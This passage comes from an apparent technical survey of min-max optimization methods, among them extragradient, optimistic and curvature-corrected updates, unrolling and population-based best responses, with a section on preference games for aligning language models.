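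Taking several ascent steps for each learner step also speeds up the adversary. This helps when a larger adversary step size would be unstable, but each extra step requires another gradient evaluation. Yang and colleagues note that Φ has a smoothness constant of up to 2κℓ, so the learner needs order κ/ε² steps even against a perfect adversary. Staying close to the best response takes about κ ascent steps per learner step, up to logarithmic factors, so the total is again κ²/ε². Running the ascent to convergence, or differentiating through it, is a separate approach with its own drawbacks.

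None of these rules gives the ratio for a real network, because nobody knows the network's κ. The adversary's curvature varies from point to point and may be zero in some directions, and Li and colleagues point out that the prescribed ratio κ² then tends to infinity. In practice, people choose the ratio by trial and error. Decaying the learner's learning rate raises the ratio during a run, although in adversarial training it also affects overfitting.

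### Fast convergence to the wrong reply

All these guarantees need the adversary's local search to lead to a global best response, at least near the solution. Doan notes that finding only a stationary point of the adversary's problem is likely to harm the learner's solution. Suppose that

$$f(x,y) = b_1(y)\,\big(1+(x-1)^2\big) + b_2(y)\,\big(1+(x+1)^2\big),$$

where b₁ and b₂ are smooth bumps of height 1 that don't overlap. If the adversary starts on the first bump, it climbs to the top and stays there, and the learner converges to x = 1 with a loss of 1. But an adversary on the second bump could raise the loss to 5. The worst-case loss is smallest at x = 0, where it is 2. The learner's final point is a local Nash point, so it attracts GDA at every ratio, and a faster adversary only gets to the wrong reply sooner.

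Training can also keep cycling even when the adversary learns fast. Hsieh and colleagues' loss, xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), has two local maxima in y when x is near 0, one near y = 1 and one near y = −1. While y is near 1, the learner lowers x. Once x is negative, the other maximum is higher, but the adversary stays near the first until that maximum disappears at x ≈ −0.385ε. The adversary then jumps to y ≈ −1.15, and the learner starts raising x.

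This cycle is much smaller than the one at equal speeds. For ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss peaks at about 0.0067 instead of 4.3, and its minimum is 0.0025. Shrinking the cycle this much requires a ratio of learning speeds well above 1/ε², which is 10,000 here.

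## Extragradient and optimistic steps

A faster adversary adds damping only if the adversary's objective is curved in its own variables. The objective xy has no such curvature, so GDA fails on it at every timescale ratio. Extragradient and optimistic methods keep the step sizes equal and change the gradient instead, so that each player responds to the predicted next positions of both players.

It helps to treat the two players as a single point z = (x, y) and to write F(z) = (∇ₓf, −∇_y f). A simultaneous GDA step then takes z to z − ηF(z). Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes this step only to look ahead. It then goes back and moves from the original point with the gradient it found at the look-ahead point:

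$$\bar z_t = z_t - \eta F(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta F(\bar z_t).$$

On xy, F(z) = (y, −x). From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the look-ahead point is (1, 0.1), slightly farther from the origin. The gradient there gives F = (0.1, −1), so the actual step goes from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly closer. In general, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

$$(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4,$$

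which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps.

Optimistic GDA saves the look-ahead evaluation by reusing the previous gradient:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\big[\,F(z_t) + \big(F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)\big].$$

The inner bracket is the latest change in the gradient, used as an estimate of the next change. The first step has no earlier gradient, so it is an ordinary GDA step. On xy with η = 0.1, optimistic GDA also reaches about 0.61 of the starting distance in 100 steps, but with 100 gradient evaluations instead of extragradient's 200. With 100 evaluations, extragradient would only reach 0.78. However, extragradient converges on xy for any step size below 1, while optimistic GDA converges only below about 0.58.

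Extragradient and optimistic GDA each need enough extra memory to hold one more copy of both players' parameters. Extragradient stores the original weights while it evaluates the gradient at another point, and optimistic GDA stores the previous gradient.

### Approximating an implicit step

Both methods approximate the proximal point method described earlier, whose step can also be written as a move with the gradient at the point where the step ends:

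$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta F(z_{t+1}).$$

This is an implicit equation, because the unknown point appears on both sides. Extragradient replaces the unknown point with a GDA guess, and optimistic GDA extrapolates the gradient from the last two points. On xy the exact step divides the squared distance by 1 + η², and

$$\frac{1}{1+\eta^2} = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4 - \eta^6 + \dots$$

Extragradient reproduces the first three terms.

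The same comparison with the flow explains why extragradient moves inward. To second order, an extragradient step moves z by ηv + η²Jv, where v = −F is the GDA direction and J is its Jacobian. The flow moves z by ηv + (η²/2)Jv. The difference, or drift, is exactly opposite to the one Rosca and colleagues found for GDA, so on xy it pulls the iterates inward instead of pushing them outward.

This extra damping can make extragradient converge to a correct solution where simultaneous GDA with equal step sizes fails. On −x² + 4xy − y², for example, extragradient converges to the local minimax point at the origin for step sizes below about 0.29. The damping can equally make it converge to a false solution, such as the origin of x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy.

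### The weak Minty condition

In convex-concave games, extragradient's convergence is a classical result. In other games it needs a different assumption. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, proposed the weak Minty condition. It requires a stationary point z* such that, for every z,

$$\langle F(z),\, z - z^* \rangle \;\ge\; \rho\,\|F(z)\|^2.$$

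With ρ = 0 this is the ordinary Minty condition, under which the GDA direction −F(z) never points away from z*. The loss xy satisfies it because the inner product is zero everywhere, and some families of nonconvex losses satisfy it too. With a negative ρ, the GDA direction can point away from z*, within a limit that depends on the size of the gradient. The condition relates each point only to one fixed z*, so it doesn't restrict how the gradients at two arbitrary points are related.

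A modified extragradient method, EG+, can make use of this. It looks ahead by γ but then moves by a shorter step α:

$$\bar z = z - \gamma F(z), \qquad z^{+} = z - \alpha F(\bar z).$$

Let L be the smoothness constant and let γ be at most 1/L. Then F changes by at most ‖F(z)‖ between z and z̄, which implies that ⟨F(z̄), F(z)⟩ is at least half of ‖F(z̄)‖². Expanding the squared distance to z* and applying the weak Minty condition at z̄ gives

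$$\|z^{+}-z^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|z-z^*\|^2 - \alpha\,(\gamma + 2\rho - \alpha)\,\|F(\bar z)\|^2.$$

The distance to z* therefore falls at every step as long as α is below γ + 2ρ and the gradient isn't zero. If ρ is negative, this condition requires a look-ahead step γ longer than 2|ρ| and a second step α shorter than γ − 2|ρ|. The distance measures progress, which the loss does not, but computing it during training requires knowing z*.

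Diakonikolas and colleagues used γ = 1/L and α = 1/(2L), and their proof covers ρ > −1/(8L) in the notation above. From any starting point, the smallest gradient found after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For ρ = 0, L = 1 and a starting distance of 1 from z*, their bound guarantees a gradient below 0.01 within 80,000 steps, regardless of the number of variables. The condition only has to hold at points no farther from z* than twice the starting distance.

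Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, widened the range to ρ > −1/(2L) and allowed for constraints. Their method calculates the second step from gradients it has already evaluated, so the adjustment costs almost nothing. They also proved that the range is tight in the following sense. If γ = 1/L and α is a fixed fraction of γ, then for every ρ at or below

$$-\frac{1-\alpha/\gamma}{2L}$$

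there is a problem on which EG+ doesn't converge.

The earlier quadratic −x²/2 + Axy + y²/2 illustrates these limits. Here ρ = −1/(1 + A²) and L = √(1 + A²), so a stronger coupling A makes the condition easier to meet. At A = 3, ρ is −0.1, which is above the limit of −0.158, but plain extragradient still moves away from the origin at every step size. With γ = 1/L, the distance from the origin grows by about 8% per step when α = γ/2 and shrinks by about 4.5% when α = γ/5. At A = 1, ρ is −0.5, which is below the limit of −0.354, and no α gives convergence with γ = 1/L.

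The run that converges reaches a stationary point that is not a solution of the game, as the proximal point method also does on this game. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee only convergence to a stationary point.

### Polar games and longer look-ahead steps

Pethick and colleagues built test problems, which they call polar games, by choosing how fast a trajectory moves toward or away from the origin at each radius. Their main example is

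$$F(x,y) = \big(x\,g - y,\;\; y\,g + x\big), \qquad g = \tfrac{a}{16}\,(r^2-1)(16r^2-9), \qquad r^2 = x^2+y^2.$$

The flow −F rotates around the origin while g controls the radius. Inside r = 3/4, trajectories spiral into the origin. Between 3/4 and 1 they move outward, and beyond 1 they move inward, so the circle at r = 1 attracts trajectories from both sides. Changing a changes ρ but does not move the cycles. At a = 1/3, ρ is just above −1/(8L), at a = 3/4 it is between −1/(2L) and −1/(3L), and at a = 1 it is below −1/(2L).

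The third case is outside the proven range for a look-ahead step of 1/L. But L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes anywhere in the permitted region, and the rate near the current point is often lower. Pethick and colleagues therefore use the Jacobian to estimate the local rate, choose the step from that estimate, and shorten it only if a check fails. Their proof requires the look-ahead steps to stay above −2ρ, which is possible even for some ρ below −1/(2L). In their experiment, this version, called CurvatureEG+, reached the origin of the polar game with a = 1.

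A polar game has two players but isn't zero-sum. For a true min-max problem they used

$$f(x,y) = xy + \psi(x) - \psi(y), \qquad \psi(z) = \tfrac{1}{3}z^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}z^4 + \tfrac{2}{21}z^6,$$

with limits on both variables. The origin is a global Nash point, with an attracting cycle farther out, and ρ is above −1/(2L). Here escaping the cycle leads to a real solution. The result is less attractive on the game by Hsieh and colleagues with a stable point near (0.08, 0.41). EG+ ended in the attracting cycle and CurvatureEG+ converged to the stationary point, which is a false solution.

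Hsieh and colleagues proved that extragradient can't avoid attracting cycles when its steps shrink to zero. A method can escape such a cycle if its look-ahead step stays long, but only if the step is long enough. On their game, the look-ahead step of EG+ was too short to escape, while CurvatureEG+ escaped with a longer, adaptive step.

Böhm analyzed OGDA+, the optimistic GDA counterpart to EG+, in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022). According to *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022), OGDA+ has the same 1/√T rate as EG+ on unconstrained problems. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) gives a faster method, whose gradient shrinks as 1/T, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many. This method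 needs a stronger assumption, negative comonotonicity, which requires the weak Minty inequality to hold for every pair of points, not only pairs that include z*.

It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. Checking the weak Minty condition requires z* and a bound that holds over a large region. Pethick and colleagues tested only two-variable games and left GANs to future work.

### How gradient noise undoes the look-ahead

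Training on minibatches adds noise to every gradient, and on xy extragradient handles noise badly. Suppose each evaluation of F has an independent error with mean zero and total variance σ². The look-ahead correction reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about η² per step, and the noise adds about η²σ². The two balance when the expected squared distance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\eta^2}{1-\eta^2},$$

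or about σ² for small η. Shorter steps don't help. In ordinary minimization of x²/2, the pull toward the solution is proportional to η and the noise to η², so the remaining error shrinks with the step size. On xy both are proportional to η², and decaying η during the run weakens them equally.

Noise can even make extragradient diverge. Suppose each minibatch has the loss cxy, where c is 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. The average loss is xy, and every minibatch gradient vanishes at the solution. If the look-ahead and the update use different minibatches, the expected squared distance to the solution grows by about 2.2% per step at η = 0.1, because a look-ahead with c = 0 doesn't move and the update that follows is a plain GDA step. Using the same minibatch for both makes the expected squared distance fall by about 3.4% per step, but it doesn't remove the error floor in the first example.

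Making the update step shorter than the look-ahead step lowers the noise floor. On the game xy, with a look-ahead of γ and an update of α, each step shrinks the expected squared distance to the solution by a fraction of about 2αγ, while noise adds about α²σ²(1 + γ²). For γ = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the expected squared distance settles near 0.013σ². If γ stays fixed and α decays slowly enough, this distance goes to zero. Yu-Guan Hsieh and co-workers proposed separate step sizes for noisy extragradient in 2020, with both decreasing over time. Pethick and colleagues tested a heuristic variant with a constant look-ahead on their min-max example, adding Gaussian noise to the gradients. Standard stochastic extragradient cycled, while the variant escaped the attracting cycle.

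Variance reduction reduces the noise in the gradient estimates. The algorithm occasionally computes the gradient over the whole dataset at a reference point. At each step, it takes the minibatch gradient at the current point, subtracts the same minibatch's gradient at the reference point, and adds the stored full gradient. The result is correct on average, and its error vanishes as the current point and the reference point approach each other. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019), by Chavdarova and co-workers, combines this technique with extragradient. The technique requires extra computation for the occasional passes over all the data and the gradient evaluations at the reference point.

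A remedy that needs less computation is to average points and continue training from the average. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) adapts an existing algorithm called Lookahead, which saves the current point, runs k ordinary steps, and returns part of the way to the saved point. On xy with η = 0.1, 16 steps of GDA cover about a quarter of a turn and increase the distance from the solution by 8%. The midpoint between the start and end of this arc is at 0.73 of the starting distance. The choice of k matters, because after 63 steps GDA has made a full turn and the midpoint is 18% farther out than the start.

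Lookahead can stop training from diverging because it starts the next steps from the averaged point, whereas the exponential averages that Yazıcı and colleagues used leave the training run unchanged. In the bilinear test in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, Lookahead converged when combined with standard gradient methods and performed well with high-variance gradients. The paper's best GAN reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 12.19 on CIFAR-10 (lower is better), a competitive score in 2020, and beat BigGAN, a model 30 times larger. This is evidence that Lookahead works in practice, but the two models have different architectures, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the score came from suppressing rotation.

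### Preference games between language models

More recent work applies both methods to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to score each response, and then trains the language model to score highly. Scores always produce a ranking, but a population's preferences may not fit one, because a majority may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A.

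Nash learning from human feedback replaces the scores with a game. The learner and the adversary are both policies, meaning probability distributions over responses to a prompt. The learner's loss is the probability that a judge prefers the adversary's response. At a Nash point, the learner wins at least half the time against any policy. Because the game is symmetric, a single model can play both sides (self-play). The loss is bilinear in the two policies' probabilities, so the same rotation occurs as on xy.

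Plain self-play, in the form of online mirror descent, raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its win rate r_t against the current policy π_t:

$$\log \pi_{t+1} = \log \pi_t + \eta\, r_t + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose there are three responses in a cycle, and each always beats the next. The Nash policy chooses all three equally often. Near that policy, each update multiplies the distance from it, measured in log-probabilities, by about √(1 + η²/12), so the latest policy spirals away. Only the average of the policies approaches the Nash policy, and running an average of many language models is impractical.

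In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the previous win rates to predict the next ones. Their method, ONPO, amounts to replacing ηr_t in the update with 2ηr_t − ηr_{t−1}, which is the optimistic step from the beginning of this section applied to log-probabilities. They prove that the average policy's total exploitability falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for plain self-play. In practice they use the last policy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

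They trained two models with ONPO and with INPO, a plain mirror-descent method:

| Base model | Benchmark | INPO | ONPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 35.3% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard, win rate | 25.3% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.46 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, win rate | 37.0% | 36.4% |
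| Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.40 |

ONPO did better than INPO in five of the six comparisons. But INPO penalizes distance from a fixed reference model and ONPO doesn't, so the optimistic step isn't the only difference between them.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty of strength β, which keeps each player near the reference model and damps the rotation. EGPO computes win rates against the current policy, takes a look-ahead step, and then updates the original policy using win rates against the look-ahead policy. With exact win rates, each step multiplies the latest policy's KL divergence from the penalized game's equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. With noisy win rates, the bound has an additional error term proportional to σ²/β. Like the floor on xy, this term doesn't shrink with the step size.

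The theorem assumes a separate parameter for every possible response, and the permitted step size shrinks as the number of responses grows. A language model has far too many possible responses for the theorem to give a useful rate. The practical version replaces each half-step with one gradient step on a squared-error loss over pairs of responses, which avoids solving an inner optimization problem.

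Zhou and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on prompts from a safety dataset. EGPO's two best checkpoints won 56.4% to 57.9% of the time against the two best from plain mirror-descent self-play. Against the reference model, EGPO won about 77% of the time and plain self-play about 72%. The preference model that supplied the training signal also judged these comparisons. All methods ran for ten epochs, but EGPO needs two evaluations per update, so equal epochs don't mean equal computation. In small simulations with exact win rates, plain self-play did about as well as EGPO when the penalty β was large, and EGPO's advantage was greatest at the smallest β, 0.01. This fits the theory, since a strong penalty already provides damping.

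Other parts of the pipeline can matter as much as the update rule. Nash-MD, the first method of this kind, is neither optimistic nor extragradient, yet it won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF-trained model on summarization, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, which also has no optimistic step. Three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. In a separate set of runs, leaving out either the stronger model's reference answers or the replay of earlier preference pairs lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. ONPO's advantage over INPO on the same benchmark is similar, at 4.4 and 7.5 points. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge,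 so their gains are uncertain too.

All these experiments compare finished models with each other or with fixed references. Measuring exploitability would require training a new opponent against the final policy.

The theory fits better when the set of responses is small. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged, samples N responses to a prompt, and runs a two-step mirror-descent method on the N probabilities, which start out equal. Each response has its own parameter, as the convergence proofs assume, and the updates have a closed form. Most of the computation goes to comparing the responses with one another, which takes on the order of N² queries to the judge, or about a thousand for 32 responses.

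## Methods that anticipate or compute the opponent's best response

Extragradient and optimistic steps anticipate one short move. Other methods compute more of the opponent's reaction, from its next gradient step to a complete best response. The methods that need the least computation correct the GDA direction with second derivatives. They need only the product of the second-derivative matrix with a given vector (a Hessian-vector product), which automatic differentiation computes without forming the full matrix, in a small multiple of the time needed to compute a gradient.

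### Curvature corrections

As before, let v be the GDA direction and J = S + A its Jacobian, where S contains each player's own curvature and A the coupling between them. Consensus optimization, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed for GANs, doesn't predict the opponent at all. Both players add a penalty on half the squared length of v, and the update becomes

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(v - \gamma J^{\top} v), \qquad -\gamma J^{\top} v = \gamma A v - \gamma S v.$$

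On xy, v points along the circle and the correction is −γ(x, y), which points straight at the solution. The correction requires one extra backpropagation through the squared gradient, about as much computation as one Hessian-vector product. In CIFAR-10 experiments with three convolutional layers, consensus optimization needed no batch normalization, kept both losses almost constant and ended with a slightly better Inception Score than alternating GDA with batch normalization. It became less stable in deeper networks, which Mescheder and colleagues attribute to gradient sizes that differ greatly between layers.

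The penalty is smallest wherever the gradients vanish, whether or not the point is a solution. Near a stationary point, the correction pulls inward in every direction that J doesn't map to zero, so a large enough γ makes every stationary point with an invertible J attracting. At the origin of −x² + y², both players have their worst choice. GDA moves away at rate 2, but the penalty pulls back at rate 4γ, so with small steps consensus optimization converges there for any γ above ½. *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) reports this convergence in a simulation with γ = 1. According to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, the penalty can also make points that aren't solutions attracting in GAN training.

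Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) keeps only the coupling part of the correction:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(v + \lambda A v).$$

Symplectic gradient adjustment replaces the learner's gradient ∇ₓf with ∇ₓf + λf_xy∇_y f. If λ equals the step size, this approximates the learner's gradient after the adversary takes one GDA step. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) compute Av from two Jacobian-vector products, which takes about as much computation as two extra backpropagations. Extragradient contains the same coupling term, but its update adds Sv, while the consensus optimization update subtracts it.

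Without coupling, SGA is just GDA, so it leaves the origin of −x² + y². It can still fail when a strong rotation surrounds a weakly repelling point. An example from Letcher and colleagues has the same dynamics as the loss

$$-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x^2 - xy + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}y^2.$$

GDA moves outward at rate ε and the adjustment pulls inward at rate λ, so SGA converges to the worst choice for both players when λ exceeds ε. To prevent this, they check whether GDA and the adjustment would each shorten the gradient. If one would shorten it and the other would lengthen it, they make λ negative so that the adjustment pushes outward. In one test, a GAN had to learn a 75-dimensional normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. Ordinary training got the spread right in only one direction, while SGA got it approximately right in all of them.

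Competitive gradient descent (CGD) takes the anticipation further. At each step, the players solve a simplified game that contains their current gradients, the coupling between them and a penalty on long moves. Its Nash point gives the update

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(I-\eta A)^{-1} v = z_t + \eta\,\big(v + \eta A v + \eta^2 A^2 v + \dots\big).$$

The term v alone is the best move if the opponent doesn't move. Adding ηAv gives the best move if the opponent takes a GDA step, and adding η²A²v gives the best move if the opponent expects a GDA step from the player. The series converges only when the coupling is weak relative to 1/η, but the inverse exists for every η. On the loss 6xy with η = 0.2, a CGD step reduces the distance to the solution by 36%, whereas stopping the series after ηAv increases it by 28%.

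Schäfer and Anandkumar compute the matrix inverse in their update with the conjugate gradient method, which needs two products with the mixed second derivatives per iteration. They do this for only one player, because the other's best move then follows directly. They leave out each player's own curvature because, on a nonconvex loss, including it could make a player solve for its worst move instead of its best.

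In the CGD paper, a small GAN was trained on two clusters of points at several step sizes between 0.005 and 0.4. SGA, consensus optimization and optimistic GDA diverged each time, while CGD found both clusters. The paper acknowledges that tuning might make the other methods work. But CGD can converge to false solutions. On the earlier quadratic −x²/2 + Axy + y²/2 with A = 3, it converges to the worst point for both players at any step size above 0.25.

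### Following the best response as it moves

Follow-the-Ridge treats the players differently, since only the adversary gets to react. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, call the curve of the adversary's local best responses a ridge. When the learner moves by Δx, the ridge moves by −f_yy⁻¹f_yxΔx. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step, and the adversary adds the ridge's movement to its own step:

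$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_x \nabla_x f, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y f + \eta_x f_{yy}^{-1} f_{yx} \nabla_x f.$$

For the function −x² + 4xy − y², the ridge is y = 2x. From (1, 2) with step size 0.05, the learner moves to x = 0.7. GDA would leave the adversary at y = 2, but the correction moves it to y = 1.4, back on the ridge.

The correction cancels the effect of the learner's move on the adversary's lag. Near a stationary point, the update's eigenvalues are those of

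$$I + \eta_y f_{yy} \quad\text{and}\quad I - \eta_x\,(f_{xx} - f_{xy} f_{yy}^{-1} f_{yx}).$$

These are the two matrices in the second-derivative test for a local minimax point, so with small enough steps the method converges near any point that passes the test and leaves stationary points that clearly fail it. GDA does this only if the adversary learns fast enough. The method's eigenvalues are all real, so there is no rotation, and ordinary momentum speeds up convergence. In Wang and colleagues' test on 3x² + 4xy + y², GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA, SGA and consensus optimization all converged to the origin, even though y = 0 is the adversary's worst reply to x = 0, while Follow-the-Ridge moved away from it.

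Inverting f_yy takes a lot of computation, and the inverse may not exist. For f(x, y) = xy, it never exists because f_yy is zero. For GANs, Wang and colleagues added a small weight penalty to the discriminator and used conjugate gradient. Conjugate gradient needs a definite matrix, and f_yy may not be definite, so they solved a system with f_yy² instead. This takes two Hessian-vector products per conjugate gradient iteration and squares the condition number, which makes each update slow when f_yy is ill-conditioned.

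The guarantee is also only local. On Hsieh and colleagues' loss xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), f_yy is zero where the local maximum near y = 1 disappears, so the correction becomes infinite there. Daskalakis and colleagues tested Follow-the-Ridge on another two-variable loss, in which the adversary's quadratic term changes sign at distance 1 from the solution. When it started far from the solution, it ended at corners of the permitted square that were not solutions. To reach the solution, it had to start even closer than GDA did.

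On a GAN with three clusters, Follow-the-Ridge drove the gradients to nearly zero, and the final point met the necessary second-derivative conditions for a local minimax point. Consensus optimization also found all three clusters but had not converged after 50,000 iterations. On MNIST images of zeros and ones, the gradients fell much faster with Follow-the-Ridge than with GDA, but the generated images weren't clearly better. There is little evidence for larger networks. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) proposes using Follow-the-Ridge for generative models that run on quantum computers and derives the second derivatives for these models explicitly.

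When second derivatives take too much compute, gradients at several points can replace them. Shugart and Altschuler show that their pairs of positive and negative steps approximate consensus optimization in this way.

### Unrolling the adversary's steps

Follow-the-Ridge extrapolates the adversary's reaction from a single point. Unrolling simulates it. Metz, Poole, Pfau and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the method for GANs in 2016. Starting from the current y, it runs k ascent steps with x fixed and reaches y_k. The learner then descends f(x, y_k), treating y_k as a function of x:

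$$\frac{d}{dx} f(x,y_k) = \nabla_x f(x,y_k) + \left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y f(x,y_k).$$

The adversary discards the simulated steps and makes its usual update from y. The second term is zero at an unconstrained best response, as Danskin's theorem implies, but it can be large after only a few steps.

The loss −x² + 4xy − y² can be written as 3x² − (y − 2x)². Each ascent step multiplies the gap y − 2x by 1 − 2η, so after k steps the learner faces

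$$3x^2 - \rho^2 (y-2x)^2, \qquad \rho = (1-2\eta)^k.$$

With η = 0.05, the learner's curvature rises from −2 without unrolling to 0.75 after two steps and 5.0 after ten, close to the worst-case loss's curvature of 6. Ten steps reduce the error that the adversary's lag causes in the learner's gradient to 12% of its original size. Without the second term, the figure would be 35%, because the error would be proportional to ρ instead of ρ².

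On the ring of eight clusters, Metz and co-authors found that ten unrolled steps let the generator spread over the whole ring, while the ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster. Unrolling k steps requires storing k sets of adversary weights and the intermediate results of each step. For an adversary with 10 million weights in 32-bit precision, the weights alone take about 400 megabytes for ten steps. The backward pass also requires Hessian-vector products at every step. Mescheder and colleagues describe unrolling as stabilizing but cumbersome to implement.

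A short unroll is biased toward the adversary's current position. If κ = 100 and the ascent steps have size 1/ℓ, ten steps close only about 10% of the gap in the flattest direction. The learner can also exploit the limit on k by flattening the loss around the adversary's starting point, which shrinks the simulated steps and can lower f(x, y_k) without lowering the worst-case loss.

### A fixed algorithm as the adversary

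Full inner maximization would give the learner the gradient of Φ, but with a neural adversary nobody can guarantee a global maximum. Fiez, Jin, Netrapalli and Ratliff proposed in 2021 to analyze the adversary's actual algorithm instead. If the adversary restarts for every x and runs a fixed procedure 𝒜, such as a set number of ascent steps, its reply depends only on x. With several procedures or starting points, the learner minimizes

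$$\Psi(x) = \max_i f(x, \mathcal{A}_i(x)).$$

Substituting the adversary's response into the loss gives the learner an ordinary minimization problem. For example, if the loss is xy, an adversary that starts from y = 0 and takes k gradient ascent steps of size η reaches y = kηx. The learner's loss is then kηx², which gradient descent minimizes without cycling.

Fiez and co-authors proved that if the procedures are smooth functions of x, their algorithm makes steady progress, can't enter a limit cycle and finds an approximate stationary point of Ψ in polynomially many steps. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because such a point need not be stationary for the adversary in the original game.

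The guarantee covers only the procedures used in training. In the earlier two-bump loss, an adversary that always starts on the first bump leads the learner to the false solution at x = 1. If the adversary also tries starting on the second bump, Ψ equals the worst-case loss and the learner moves to x = 0. Attacks in adversarial training have the same weakness if none of their starting points leads to the strongest perturbation.

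Longer procedures can also make Ψ harder to minimize. Where the adversary's loss curves upward, each ascent step can amplify a small change in x by a factor of up to 1 + ηℓ. With ηℓ = 0.1, 100 steps can amplify it almost 14,000 times. The guarantee is polynomial in the procedure's smoothness constants, but those constants can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Replying to a population

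Even exact best responses don't prevent cycling if each player responds only to its opponent's latest move. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock again. Schäfer and Anandkumar compare GDA's cycling to this sequence.

In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player plays the best reply to the mixture of all its opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and, when two replies are equally good, choose the one they didn't just play. They then play paper twice, because paper is the best reply both to rock and to an equal mixture of rock and paper. Paper and scissors are now equally good, so both players switch to scissors for three rounds, then play rock for three, paper for three, and so on. After 100 rounds, each has played rock 34 times and paper and scissors 33 times each.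 A new opponent could gain at most 0.01 per game on average against this mixture, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

Replying only to the latest move would also lead to an average of one third each, but only because the game is symmetric. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Replying to the latest move would still produce each move equally often, and a new opponent could gain one third of a point per game against that average by always playing rock. The averages in fictitious play do converge to equilibrium, as Robinson proved in 1951 for every finite two-player zero-sum game. The individual moves may keep cycling, and convergence can be very slow in games with many actions.

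The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the mixture more efficiently. Each player keeps a list of strategies. The method computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these lists, then finds each player's best response to the opponent's mixture among all possible strategies and adds it to that player's list. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists start with rock, both players add paper. Both players always play paper in the next restricted equilibrium, so both add scissors. In the equilibrium after that, they play each strategy one third of the time. The method stops there because no response improves on this mixture, which is an exact equilibrium of the full game. The method stops in any finite game because each round before the last adds a new strategy, but it may have to list most of the strategies first.

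Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from Lanctot and co-workers in 2017, extend this to games with too many strategies to list. Each best response is a policy, typically a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning against a mixture of the opponent's earlier policies. PSRO estimates the payoff for each pair of policies from simulated games and uses a separate rule to choose the next mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest policy reproduces the rock-paper-scissors cycle, equal weights give a version of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Every round requires new training runs, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of policies per side. Going from 20 policies per side to 21 adds 41 pairings.

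### When the best response is only approximate

A trained network may come close to the best response without reaching it, and even a small shortfall in loss can distort the learner's gradient. Under the PŁ condition, if the adversary is within δ of the maximum loss, the gradient error can be as large as

$$\ell\,\sqrt{2\delta/\mu}.$$

For ℓ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.14. If the learner's true gradient is smaller than that, the step may go in the wrong direction.

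In double oracle and PSRO, approximate responses also make the stopping rule unreliable. If every response is within δ of the best one, each player's exploitability is at most δ when neither player can improve and the algorithm stops. But nobody knows δ for a trained network. Suppose training never finds scissors in rock-paper-scissors. The population then contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and no new response improves on it. The measured exploitability is zero, although scissors would win every game. Training several responses from different initial weights makes this failure less likely, but they may all miss the same strategy.

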